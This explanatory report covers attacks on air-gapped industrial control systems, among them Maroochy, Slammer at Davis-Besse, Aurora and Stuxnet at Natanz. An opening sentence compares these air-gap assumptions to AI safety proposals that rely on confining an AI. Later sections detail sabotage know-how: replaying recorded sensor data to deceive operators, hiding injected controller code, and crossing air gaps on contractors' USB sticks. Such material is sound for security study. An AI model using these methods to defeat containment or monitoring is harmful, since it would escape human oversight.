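# Cyberattacks on isolated industrial control systems and the limits of physical closure

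## Isolated control systems before 2010 and the failures they were designed for

An industrial control system is the set of computers, controllers and networks that runs a physical process such as a refinery, a water supply, a power grid or a uranium enrichment plant. Engineers also call it operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology. For decades most of these systems sat behind fences and locked doors and had little contact with other networks, and engineers assessed a plant's safety on the assumption that nothing from outside would interfere with it. Since 2007 attackers have gained access to several such systems and, in some cases, damaged the machinery. Some proposals for making AI safe now make the same assumption, since they would prove an AI system safe on condition that it works inside a closed facility.

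### The control loop and the systems around it

A control loop can keep a vessel of gas at a steady pressure. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the set point, the value the engineers want. The controller then works out a correction and sends it to a valve, which opens or closes a little. The pressure changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that each cycle of such a loop can take from milliseconds to minutes.

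The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and breakers in real time. It often calculates the correction by adding three terms: the present error, the accumulated error, and the rate at which the error is changing. Only the sensor and the valve touch the gas. The controller works from the sensor's reading, and it calculates a correction in the same way whether or not that reading is accurate.

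A plant runs many loops at once, and the output of one may serve as the set point of another. Operators monitor them through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that gathers and displays measurements, raises alarms and sends commands to the equipment. On a pipeline or a grid, the equipment is spread over a region, so measurements and commands travel by telephone line, fibre, radio or satellite. Grid substations also contain protection relays, which open circuit breakers when they measure a fault, to save equipment from damage. A relay can do this using its own local program, without waiting for the control centre.

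Engineers use an engineering workstation to write controller programs and load them into the PLCs. The workstation is an ordinary computer, often running the same operating system as office machines. Anyone who controls it can change what the PLCs do.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the plant down when the process becomes dangerous. In the example, the SIS would have its own pressure sensor and its own valve on the feed line, which it would close if the pressure passed a fixed limit. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a German control-security consultant, distinguishes production systems from protection systems, which do nothing useful on a normal day. According to NIST, engineers historically kept the SIS physically and logically separate from the rest of the control system, with an air gap between them.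 Some newer designs let the two communicate, which gives operators a better view of the safety equipment but also connects it to a network.

### Physical closure and degrees of isolation

Physical closure means engineering a facility so that only foreseen influences reach the process. Walls keep out weather and people, dedicated wiring keeps out stray signals, and the absence of a network link keeps out other computers. Closure protects the plant and also makes it predictable, because a mathematical model that covers a short, complete list of influences will be accurate. Any safety argument that uses such a model makes a controlled-environment assumption, often unwritten, that the surroundings behave only in the ways the model allows.

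Early industrial control systems were nearly isolated. They ran on specialised hardware, used proprietary protocols and had few links to other systems. According to NIST, owners later replaced the proprietary equipment with cheap standard computers, Ethernet and internet protocols, because managers wanted production data in the office and engineers wanted to make repairs remotely. Operational technology (OT) equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and owners must plan an outage days or weeks ahead to change its software. A controller from the isolated period could therefore end up on a modern network even though it had no encryption or password protection and too little memory to add either.

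The plants in the later cases differed a good deal in how isolated they really were. A rough scale of isolation has four steps.

| Degree of isolation | What can cross by network | Other ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Nothing | USB drives, laptops, discs, new equipment, people |
| One-way link | Data can leave; the hardware offers no path back | The same as for an air gap |
| Firewalled network with remote access | Whatever the firewall's rules allow, including logins by staff and suppliers | The same, plus any line that bypasses the firewall |
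| Internet exposure | Anything that anyone sends | Hardly needed |

A one-way link lets a plant publish its readings without accepting commands. OODA Loop (2003), a security news digest, quotes the US nuclear regulator as requiring safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only communication. Where a firewall separates the office and plant networks, NIST recommends a buffer network between them so that no traffic passes directly from one to the other.

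Wireless control networks are hard to place on the scale because they may have no cable to the outside and still be open to anyone within range who has the right transmitter.

### How engineers calculate safety

A fault in a production system usually shows because the product goes wrong. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe the safety instrumented system (SIS) as often passive, so a failure can stay hidden until a process upset calls on the system or a technician tests it. A shutdown valve may stick open in March, and nobody will find out until the December test unless the plant needs the valve before then. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protective device does not act when the plant needs it.

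The standard formula is short. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and suppose that it is constant. Let T be the time between tests, and suppose that each test finds every failure and that repair follows at once. The probability that the device has failed by a time t after the last test is then

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

where the approximation is good as long as λt is small. An upset may come at any moment between two tests, with no moment likelier than another, so the useful figure is the average of λt from 0 to T:

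PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

If λ is 2×10⁻⁷ per hour for the whole chain from sensor to valve, the chain has on average one hidden failure in about 570 years of service. With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and λT/2 is 0.000876, or about 0.0009. The exact average differs from this by less than 0.1%.

*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* cites the reliability engineer Marvin Rausand for the point that average PFD equals average unavailability, the share of time in which the device cannot do its job. A PFD of 0.0009 therefore also means just under eight hours of unavailability a year, averaged over many devices and many years. Nobody knows when those hours fall. The PFD is this small only because upsets caused by wear or bad weather are no more likely to happen during those hours than at other times.

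Real tests miss some failures, although the derivation assumes they catch them all. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) covers tests that detect some failures and leave others latent until a full overhaul. Such tests are sometimes used because a full test would mean cutting the power or stopping the flow. If the yearly test catches 90 per cent of failures and the rest wait for an overhaul every ten years, the same device has a PFD of about 0.0017, nearly double its value with perfect yearly tests.

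Engineers then combine protective layers by multiplication. Suppose that a blocked line or a failed pump drives the pressure dangerously high 0.1 times a year, that is, once a decade. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to correct the problem 1 time in 10. When the operator fails, the SIS takes over, and it fails 1 time in 1,000, which is the figure derived above with a little margin. The accident rate is

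0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per year,

or one accident in 100,000 years. No plant has run for 100,000 years. Experience can support each factor, since engineers have plenty of records of sticking valves and missed alarms, but the final number comes from the multiplication. (The simple product suits rare upsets. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* derives an expression that covers frequent ones as well.)

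The calculation assumes that failures are random, arriving at a steady rate regardless of when the plant needs protection. It also assumes that the layers are independent, so that the failure of the alarm leaves the SIS exactly as reliable as before. Even a slight dependence between the layers can make accidents much more frequent. If a single cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables both the alarm and the SIS in one upset out of 200, the two layers fail together with a probability of about 0.005 instead of 0.0001, and the accident is expected about once in 2,000 years.

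Reliability engineers include a term for failures that affect redundant channels together. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) uses the conditional probability that, once one channel of a redundant system fails in a given way, all the other working channels fail too. For example, two shutdown valves on the same pipe might each be able to stop the flow. If they fail independently, the pair's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is (λT)²/3, or about one in a million, where λ is each valve's failure rate and T is the time between tests. If 5 per cent of failures affect both valves at once, those shared failures alone contribute 0.05 × λT/2, or about 44 in a million. Nearly all the risk then comes from shared causes, so a third valve would hardly reduce it.

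IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, requires PFD calculations for random failures and handles design and software errors separately, through requirements on how engineers develop and maintain the system. This division is sensible, but λ, the shared fraction and the rate of upsets are still frequencies that engineers estimate from the past behaviour of similar equipment. The estimates hold for next year because corrosion, vibration and honest mistakes will cause failures about as often as they did last year.

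### Nature and the adversary

This report uses "nature" to mean these accidental causes, namely wear, weather, noise and honest mistakes, which are not timed or aimed to do harm. An adversary studies the system and chooses the action that harms it most. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gave the best-known account of the difference. It dealt with cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of two to five messages with which machines on a network prove who they are. Experts kept getting these protocols wrong, even though programs that short should be easy to get right. The paper argues that this happens because an opponent controls the network and can alter messages at will, so the designer is in effect programming a computer that gives wrong answers at the worst moment. It calls this Satan's computer, and calls an ordinary unreliable computer Murphy's.

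A large British bank, for example, wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy at night. It wrote each customer's PIN, in encrypted form, on the card's magnetic strip so the machine could check the PIN by itself. The bank did not link the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money.

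The same design handles accidental damage well. If dirt or a magnet scrambles the strip, the check fails and the machine refuses the card, and this could happen a million times without costing the bank anything. The bank loses money only if one particular field changes in one particular way. A thief makes that change every time, though it almost never happens by chance.

Flaws of this sort also go undetected for years, even under inspection. Anderson and Needham list one that went unnoticed for twelve years and another for seventeen, the latter in a protocol Needham had helped design in 1978. A formal analysis found one weakness in that protocol in 1989, but the seventeen-year flaw came to light only in 1995, when Lowe pointed out that an attacker could relay messages between two simultaneous conversations to impersonate one party to the other. An accident would not have exposed this flaw.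 Anderson and Needham concluded that designers should above all be explicit, including about their starting assumptions.

A deliberate attack invalidates the assumptions behind each factor in the pressure vessel calculation. The attacker can cause the upset when he wants, rather than once a decade. If he can reach both the alarm and the SIS, their failures are no longer independent. He can also disable the SIS first instead of waiting for the eight hours a year in which it happens to be out of order. Once such an attack succeeds, each factor in the product is close to 1, so the accident rate is the rate of successful attacks, which cannot be estimated from valve maintenance records. Attackers reached a plant's emergency shutdown system in 2017, in the case known as Triton. Extra equipment helps less against attacks than against wear, and NIST cautions that redundancy may not be a sufficient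 countermeasure against a malicious attack.

In the surveys of banks and electricity meters that Anderson and Needham cite, most security failures came from opportunists who exploited blunders in design and management. The first incidents in industrial control look much more like these failures than like the work of the intelligent, malicious and tireless adversary that Schneier (2001) describes in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*. Designers are still right to have that adversary in mind.

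### Three early warnings

The sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, had 142 pumping stations, which exchanged messages with a central computer over a dedicated radio network. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008), reconstruct an attack on it from court records. Vitek Boden had supervised the installation for the contractor, Hunter Watertech, for about two years. He resigned in December 1999 and applied for a job with the local council, which turned him down in January 2000. From February, he drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's control computers, issuing commands that appeared to come from a pumping station. Pumps stopped when they should have run, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. He did this at least 46 times, and spilled 800,000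 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

The engineers at first attributed the faults to installation errors, which were plausible in a new system. They reinstalled all the software, but the settings kept changing. An investigator from Hunter Watertech then began to log the radio traffic, which seemed to come from station 14. He visited the station and found it in good order, so he gave it a new number. Any later message from "station 14" therefore had to be false. Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April with the equipment inside, and a court later sentenced him to two years in prison.

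The case is a poor test of isolation, because the council had no cyber defences and Boden knew the system better than its owners did. It says more about how hard an attack can be to diagnose. A skilled person could make one look like a run of bad luck for weeks, and the attack continued while staff investigated hardware and software faults. The network was closed only in the sense that outsiders did not own the right radio, and Boden, the contractor's former site supervisor, had one.

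Three years later, a worm called Slammer, which spread by sending small packets to random internet addresses, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. OODA Loop relayed a report that the plant's staff had believed a firewall protected their network. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) found that the corporate firewall did block the port Slammer used, but a consultant who supplied software to the company had a data line that ended behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server, then spread over that line to the corporate network and on to the plant network, with no second firewall between the two networks.

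On 25 January 2003 the operators lost the display that summarises the reactor's condition for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Microsoft had released a patch in July 2002, but the plant's computer engineers had not heard of it. No one had told them either about the work the company's IT staff had done on an NRC order of February 2002, which warned of this kind of bypassing connection.

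The harm was small. The reactor had been idle for almost a year because of a hole in its lid, and the NRC reported that control and protection functions kept working. OODA Loop adds that the display had an analogue backup, which the worm could not affect. Neither of the lost systems was formally classed as safety equipment, though operators would use them to monitor pressure and temperature during an accident, as CBS News reported. So isolation held for the systems where the regulator required it, but failed on a network that people had assumed was isolated. Nobody had aimed Slammer at Davis-Besse. The worm picked addresses at random, and it still got in through the one line the engineers did not know about.

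In March 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security and the Idaho National Laboratory set out to show that an attacker could destroy a large machine by manipulating controls. The test, named Aurora, used a 2.25-megawatt, 27-ton diesel generator, according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), a study by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, explains the physics. A generator connected to the grid turns in step with it. When a breaker cuts the connection, the generator loses its load while the engine keeps pushing, so it speeds up. In EPRI's worked example, a large machine at half its rated output gains 3 hertz every second on a 60-hertz grid. If the breaker closes again while the generator and grid are out of step, the voltage difference drives a heavy current that violently twists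 the shaft. The testers repeated this until the generator broke.

Engineers had long known that connecting a machine out of step could damage it, but they treated this as a rare mistake. An AURORA attack uses breakers and relays, which are meant to protect equipment, to destroy it. Swearingen, Brunasso, Weiss and colleagues (2013), in *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, argue that existing substation protection did not react fast enough to prevent the damage.

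Specialists still disagree about how much the test proved. Engineers at SEL, a relay manufacturer, questioned whether the demonstration was valid and complained that CNN, which broadcast the video, had sensationalised the risk. Joe Weiss, on the other side of the dispute, objects in Control Global's *18 years later* to the popular story that thirty lines of code did the damage. He writes that the testers did not break into any system and used the relay's existing settings. Perry Pederson, who ran the government programme, recalls in *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014) that those who understood the physics knew beforehand that the test would destroy a generator, and that the test was valuable because it put the evidence on video.

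These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* divides such attacks into three layers: office-type computers and networks, through which an intrusion spreads; controllers, which the attacker manipulates; and physical equipment, where the damage occurs. Aurora showed that manipulating a controller can damage equipment. It did not show how an outsider would reach the relay, and EPRI writes only that attackers could "presumably" gain control of one.

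The industry responded slowly. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid sent an alert in 2007 and another in 2010, which went to nearly 1,900 utilities and generator owners. According to Swearingen and colleagues, only two utilities were installing devices to protect against the problem by 2013, although each device cost less than a few thousand dollars. All four had a stake in the matter because they worked for or with those two utilities.

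### What inspectors found behind the air gap

Many owners were relaxed about all this because they believed their control systems were out of reach, and suppliers encouraged them. In 2011 Siemens advised customers, in a security notice for one of its PLC lines, to protect the network in the ways described or isolate it with an air gap. A few months later Siemens removed the advice from all its notices, and its director of industrial security said publicly that the completely isolated control system was history. "The Air Gap: SCADA's Enduring Security Myth", a 2013 column in Communications of the ACM by Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security specialist, describes these events.

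The column includes figures from Sean McGurk, who had directed the US government's national cybersecurity centre. He said that in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, his teams had never found the operations network separate from the company's business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

Those numbers are one official's summary, without a published breakdown by industry, and nothing shows that the companies were a fair sample. They also count links between the plant and the office, not links to the internet. On the scale of isolation, they describe firewalled networks at best. Still, "in no case" out of hundreds is hard to explain by sampling alone, and an average of 11 links means that the consultant's line at Davis-Besse was not unusual. An engineer who drew such a network from memory would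 probably have left out most of the connections.

Byres also argues that cutting the network link replaces a few pathways that a company can monitor with many that it cannot. Even with every cable gone, a control system needs a steady supply of files: corrected programs from the engineering consultant, updates for the operating system and the document reader, and new recipes from the laboratory. Someone must carry these in by hand, and a USB drive, laptop or CD can bring malware with it. Slammer got into a number of control systems by a seemingly safer route, a modem on a serial line.

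The argument is sound, but Byres draws too much from it when he calls the air gap a fairy tale and recommends giving it up. Even leaky isolation hinders an attacker, who must wait for an infected laptop instead of logging in and cannot easily see the results or correct mistakes. The evidence counts against assuming that a system is isolated, but not against using an air gap as an obstacle. Swearingen and colleagues take roughly this position, arguing that isolation is very difficult to achieve and that someone with physical access can still compromise an isolated system.

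Byres allows two kinds of exception. He writes that the thermostat on his heat pump probably has a true air gap, and that he has heard the reactor controls in nuclear plants do too. He thought, then, that physical closure might be real for the highest-risk systems. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was one of these, and Stuxnet crossed the air gap between its controllers and the outside world.

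## Stuxnet, 2007 to 2010: sabotage inside an air-gapped enrichment plant

Stuxnet is malware built to sabotage uranium centrifuges, and its target was almost certainly Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Analysts have recovered two main versions. The earlier one, in circulation by November 2007, closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later one, which appeared in June 2009, changed their speed. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found the later version in June 2010, but analysts did not recognise the earlier one until 2013. In 2012 the New York Times reporter David Sanger attributed the operation to the US government, citing senior officials.

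As far as anyone outside Iran can tell, Natanz was air-gapped. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, write that its control systems had no internet connection, so the malware must have arrived on a removable drive. Stuxnet's design also suggests an air gap. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, written for the security company Symantec, found that the program contained everything it needed for the sabotage. This makes sense only if its makers expected to lose contact with it. Computers inside the plant may still have been linked to one another, and both versions of Stuxnet could pass updates between infected machines on a closed network.

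### Fragile centrifuges and the systems that kept them running

A gas centrifuge is a tall rotor that spins in a near vacuum with uranium hexafluoride gas inside it. The spin pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, so the gas nearer the centre becomes slightly richer in the lighter isotope that reactors and bombs need. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers at Natanz connected 164 of them into a cascade of 15 stages, each with 2 to 24 machines. Fresh gas entered at stage 10, and the enriched and depleted streams left at opposite ends.

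The machine, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year. Iran could make centrifuges faster than they broke, so it accepted the losses and built a control system to cope with them.

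Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves on its pipes. If a machine began to shake, the valves shut and cut it off from the cascade. This had to happen within milliseconds, because a crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas that can wreck its neighbours. But isolating several machines in one stage raised the pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve that released excess gas into a dump tank. Langner calls this arrangement the Cascade Protection System. A large Siemens PLC, the S7-417, ran it for up to six cascades at a time. A separate drive system set the rotor speeds. In each cascade, a smaller Siemens PLC, the S7-315, sent speed commands to frequency converters, which are programmable power supplies for the motors.

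The rotor was the weak point in the physical layer, the bottom of Langner's three-layer scheme. It could break if the gas pressure rose too high or if it spun at the wrong speed. One version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system, which governed the pressure, and the other attacked the drive system, which governed the speed.

### Closing the valves, 2007

McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues reconstruct the earlier attack from its code in *Stuxnet 0.5*. The malware first checked that it was in the right plant by reading the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors in the controller's project files and looking for names that fitted the modules, cascades and stages at Natanz. It then scored the 18 cascades of a module by how well they matched and selected the best six.

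After that, the code waited about a month for the process to settle. Either at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days or all of them together for more than 297 days, and the valves had to stay unchanged through 300 successive readings. Once both conditions were met, the code took 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs and outputs, one second apart, and began to play them back in a loop.

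Langner explains why the playback deceived the machinery as well as the staff. The malicious code sat between the controller's electrical signals and its legitimate program. The program kept running throughout the attack, but it was working from the recording, and its commands no longer reached any valve. The control room's screens and alarms took their data from the same controller, so they displayed the same 21 seconds of normal operation. (Control theorists study such replayed measurements as a class of attack in its own right.)

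The code then shut the isolation valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges. It closed off every machine in the first two and last two stages of the cascade and some in between, but none at stage 10, where gas was still coming in. Pressure built up in the 54 machines that remained open.

The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure. Small dedicated pressure controllers operated them, and the main PLC could configure these controllers but did not operate them directly. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal. The controllers would then have kept the valves shut.

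The valve phase ended when the pressure near the feed stage passed five times its expected value, or after about two hours. The code then opened most of the remaining valves, which probably drained the gas into the dump tank. It blocked any other changes for about seven minutes and then went back to waiting.

A fivefold rise in pressure would bring the gas close to the point at which it turns solid. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) puts the normal pressure at the rotor wall at about 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760), so a fivefold rise would bring it to 100 to 150 torr. Uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature. Solid uranium hexafluoride on the wall would unbalance or overload the rotor. If the machines in the feed stage survived, one attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges,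 or 18 per cent of a cascade.

Langner reads the same code differently. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. He thinks the attackers monitored the pressure closely to avoid this, and wanted the rotors to wear out early, preferably some time after the attack had finished. The threshold falls within the range where either could happen, so it is consistent with both readings. In either case, the attackers chose to set a limit when they could have left the valves shut.

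The pressure-vessel calculation in the previous section multiplied the chance of an upset by the chance that each layer of protection fails. At Natanz, one program caused the upset, silenced the alarm and disabled the relief valves within the same two hours. It also used the isolation valves, which were meant to protect the centrifuges, to trap the gas, much as an Aurora attack uses a breaker to destroy a generator. The protection system at Natanz guarded equipment and production, but in the 2017 Triton case attackers reached a system that protects lives.

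### Changing the speed, 2009

The later version targeted the centrifuges' rotor speed instead of the valves. Falliere and colleagues found that it looked for S7-315 controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, Vacon of Finland and Fararo Paya of Tehran. It monitored the converters for about 13 days to check that the motors were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Then, for fifteen minutes, it commanded a maximum of 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 revolutions per minute (rpm), compared with the centrifuge's normal speed of about 63,000 rpm. About 27 days later it commanded the rotors to slow to 2 hertz, or 120 rpm, and then return to normal speed. This sequence took fifty minutes. The two sequences then alternated.

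The stress in the wall of a spinning tube grows with the square of its speed, so raising the speed by a third raises the stress by about three quarters. At 1,410 hertz, the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 metres per second, and Albright and colleagues give the limit for its aluminium as roughly 440 to 450. Slowing the rotor is also dangerous because it normally runs above several critical speeds at which it vibrates strongly, and it can break each time it passes through one.

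The rotors probably never reached the ordered speeds, although most accounts say they did. The code told the converters to accelerate the rotors by about 0.35 hertz per second. Over fifteen minutes that adds 317 hertz, which would have brought them to between 79,000 and 83,000 rpm, depending on their starting speed. Albright and colleagues, who calculated this, note that such speeds might still have broken the rotors by taking them through a further resonance. The slowdown fell much further short of the ordered speed. Albright and colleagues estimate that the rotors may have slowed by less than 200 hertz before the attack ended, so they would have passed through fewer critical speeds than in Langner's account, in which they almost stop.

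A more common error is to say that Stuxnet's speed attack replayed recorded data to the control room, as the valve attack did. Kim Zetter, who wrote a well-known book on Stuxnet, repeated this in testimony to a US congressional hearing in July 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026). Langner, whose team discovered the recording routine, calls it the most widespread technical misconception about the malware. The speed attack contained no such routine, and the valve attack's version would not have worked on the speed attack's smaller controller.

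The malicious code suspended the legitimate program for as long as the attack lasted, as Falliere and colleagues agree. That program normally copied the latest speed readings into the controller's memory, where the display software looked for them. During the suspension, the memory kept the last values from before the attack, and any display would have gone on showing them. Because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, a frozen reading would have looked right.

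Both attacks would have misled an operator at a screen equally, but the speed attack was far easier to detect than the valve attack. An engineer who connected a diagnostic tool could have noticed that the control program had stopped for up to an hour. Anyone not wearing ear protection should also have heard the pitch change as 164 rotors slowed together. Although the attackers already had code to disable the Cascade Protection System, as the valve attack did, the speed attack left it working, so it would have kept isolating centrifuges as they broke.

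### How the malware crossed the gap

Controllers at Natanz needed programming when they were new and whenever the process changed. Engineers, many of whom worked for outside contractors, did this with laptops running Siemens's engineering software, often plugging them in at the controller cabinet. The air gap left this route open by design because the plant could not have run without it.

The 2007 version spread only through project files, which hold a controller's program and settings. When someone put a USB stick into an infected computer, the malware added itself to any project on the stick, then infected any other computer on which an engineer opened that project. It exploited one flaw in the Siemens software, which the company patched in 2012, and none in Windows. It looked like an ordinary, perhaps pirated, Siemens project. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service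 in November 2007, but no antivirus company recognised it for the next five years.

The 2009 version was far more aggressive and could spread by itself from a USB stick or across a local network. In its final form, it exploited four Windows flaws that had not yet been patched and used certificates stolen from two hardware companies to pass as legitimate driver software. Langner infers that the attackers had lost whatever direct access they once had to the right people's laptops, or that a different firm maintained the drive system. The oldest known sample of the new version dates from 22 June 2009, 12 days before the old one was programmed to stop spreading.

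The attackers introduced Stuxnet at a few companies and let it spread from there. Each copy logged the computers it had passed through, and Falliere and colleagues used 3,280 samples to trace some 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, which they did not name. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, identified them. Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed all installed industrial automation in Iran, and the fifth was most likely Kalaye Electric, which developed the centrifuges. The attackers targeted Foolad Technic twice and Behpajooh three times. One infection came only twelve hours after they had compiled the program. Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a USB stick for that first step, though an incorrectly set clock could also explain the short interval.

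Neither analysis documents the worm's entry into the cascade hall. That last step is an inference, but the companies' customers and the code's targets strongly support it.

Once on an engineering laptop, Stuxnet replaced the component that the Siemens software used to communicate with controllers. The replacement passed most requests through unchanged. When an engineer loaded a program onto a controller, it added the malicious code, and when he read the program back, it left that code out, so he could not find the code by checking the controller with the Siemens software.

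The attackers did not need a software flaw to get from the laptop to the controller. The PLC ran their code because it was built to run whatever the engineering software loaded. It also let programs overwrite its table of sensor readings, which is how the attackers inserted false values. Langner argues that such features are worse than bugs, because a supplier can patch a bug quickly while a feature stays in service for years. When he wrote in 2013, three years after Stuxnet was discovered, Siemens had not stopped programs from faking sensor values or attackers from replacing the communication component, so a fully updated plant would still have been vulnerable to this part of the attack.

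### Spread beyond Natanz

By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. Roughly 60 per cent of the computers were in Iran. The true total was higher, because Symantec could count only computers that had contacted the attackers' servers.

Stuxnet spread only between computers on the same network or through shared USB sticks. It did not try random internet addresses, as Slammer had. Langner points out that it could not have escaped from Natanz in the way a popular story describes, in which a programming error let the worm pass from an infected controller to an engineer's laptop that later went online. An infected controller held only the sabotage code, without the part that infects computers.

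Contractors carried the infection on their laptops to other clients, whose other contractors picked it up in turn. Some of these firms had private connections to offices abroad. Kaspersky traced the largest branch of the infection back to Behpajooh, where it began in March 2010. On 24 April it reached a company that was probably Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. From there it spread to thousands of systems in two or three months, and by July it was in Russian and Belarusian companies.

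Kaspersky thinks the attackers lost control of Stuxnet through design mistakes. Langner thinks they expected it to spread and accepted this, because every infected machine that could reach the internet sent them identifying information. The code partly supports Langner. Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB stick after three infections and was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012. These precautions show that the attackers foresaw the spread, though they may have misjudged how far it would go.

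The air gap partly explains Stuxnet's spread. The attackers could not log in to Natanz, so they needed a program that would search for its target unaided, and such a program infects many other machines along the way. The spread led to its discovery. The attackers also could not call off the attack, because the malware could not remove its code from a controller. After Iran blocked the malware's servers in August 2010, they could not send updates. Isolation failed to keep Stuxnet out, but it slowed the attack, limited what the attackers could see, and eventually led to the attack's exposure.

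### What the attackers had to know

Falliere and colleagues guessed that a core team of five to ten developers worked for about six months, with a replica of the control equipment to test on. But Langner concludes that the attackers must have tested the code on a working IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed.

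The attackers also needed details that Iran had kept even from IAEA inspectors, who did not know which controllers or frequency converters the plant used. Stuxnet's code matched the number of centrifuges in each of the 15 stages and the numbering of 21 pressure controllers per cascade. Some of this information may have come from earlier spying, since Stuxnet also collected information about the Siemens projects it found. Some was visible in Iranian television footage of the control room, where Langner could read the shape of a cascade off the screens.

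Physical closure makes a plant predictable, which helped the attackers as well as the owner. They could model the plant well enough to predict what would happen if a set number of machines in each stage went offline, and its regular operation let their code run unsupervised for weeks.

This precision made the attack vulnerable to changes in the plant. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner notes that any such change would have made the valve attack useless or crashed the controller and exposed the attack. He estimates that well over half of the development effort went into hiding it. Attackers who did not mind discovery could skip most of that work. They could also choose a target such as a substation or a chemical plant, where the same standard products are used at hundreds of sites and attackers don't need a secret cascade for testing. He therefore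 concludes that attackers other than major states could attack a plant in this way.

### How much damage it did

The usual estimate of Stuxnet's damage at Natanz is 1,000 centrifuges, which Albright and colleagues derived in December 2010 from the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. The plant had three modules of 18 cascades each, and the problems were concentrated in the second module, A26.

| Inspection date | Cascades enriching in A26 | Under vacuum, no gas | Disconnected |
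|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Eleven cascades contain 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines, which implied that these had broken. At the usual rate of 10 per cent a year, only about 150 of the roughly 5,900 centrifuges spinning in the first two modules in November 2009 would have broken in three months.

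The timing also fits. The number of cascades enriching in A26 fell from 12 in June 2009, when the new version first appeared, to six by November. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", though he denied that it had done any harm. A few days later President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

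Other facts fit less well. The older module, A24, ran almost undisturbed. Nobody could confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of converter that the malware checked for. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the three months when the centrifuges disappeared. A26 might have contained a bad batch of machines, although that would not explain why they lasted for months before they failed. Langner argues that because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers were infected, the problems described in the 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause.

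Stuxnet remains the best explanation for the losses in A26. A think tank inferred the figure for those losses from counts of disconnected machines, and repetition has made it seem more certain than the evidence justifies. The chairman of the 2025 congressional hearing still cited it, with the qualifier "reportedly".

The evidence for the 2007 attack is weaker. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that up to 20 per cent of centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase, close to the 18 per cent its analysis predicted, and that output per machine dropped sharply in late 2008 and early 2009. It added that incompetent operation could explain the crashes just as well.

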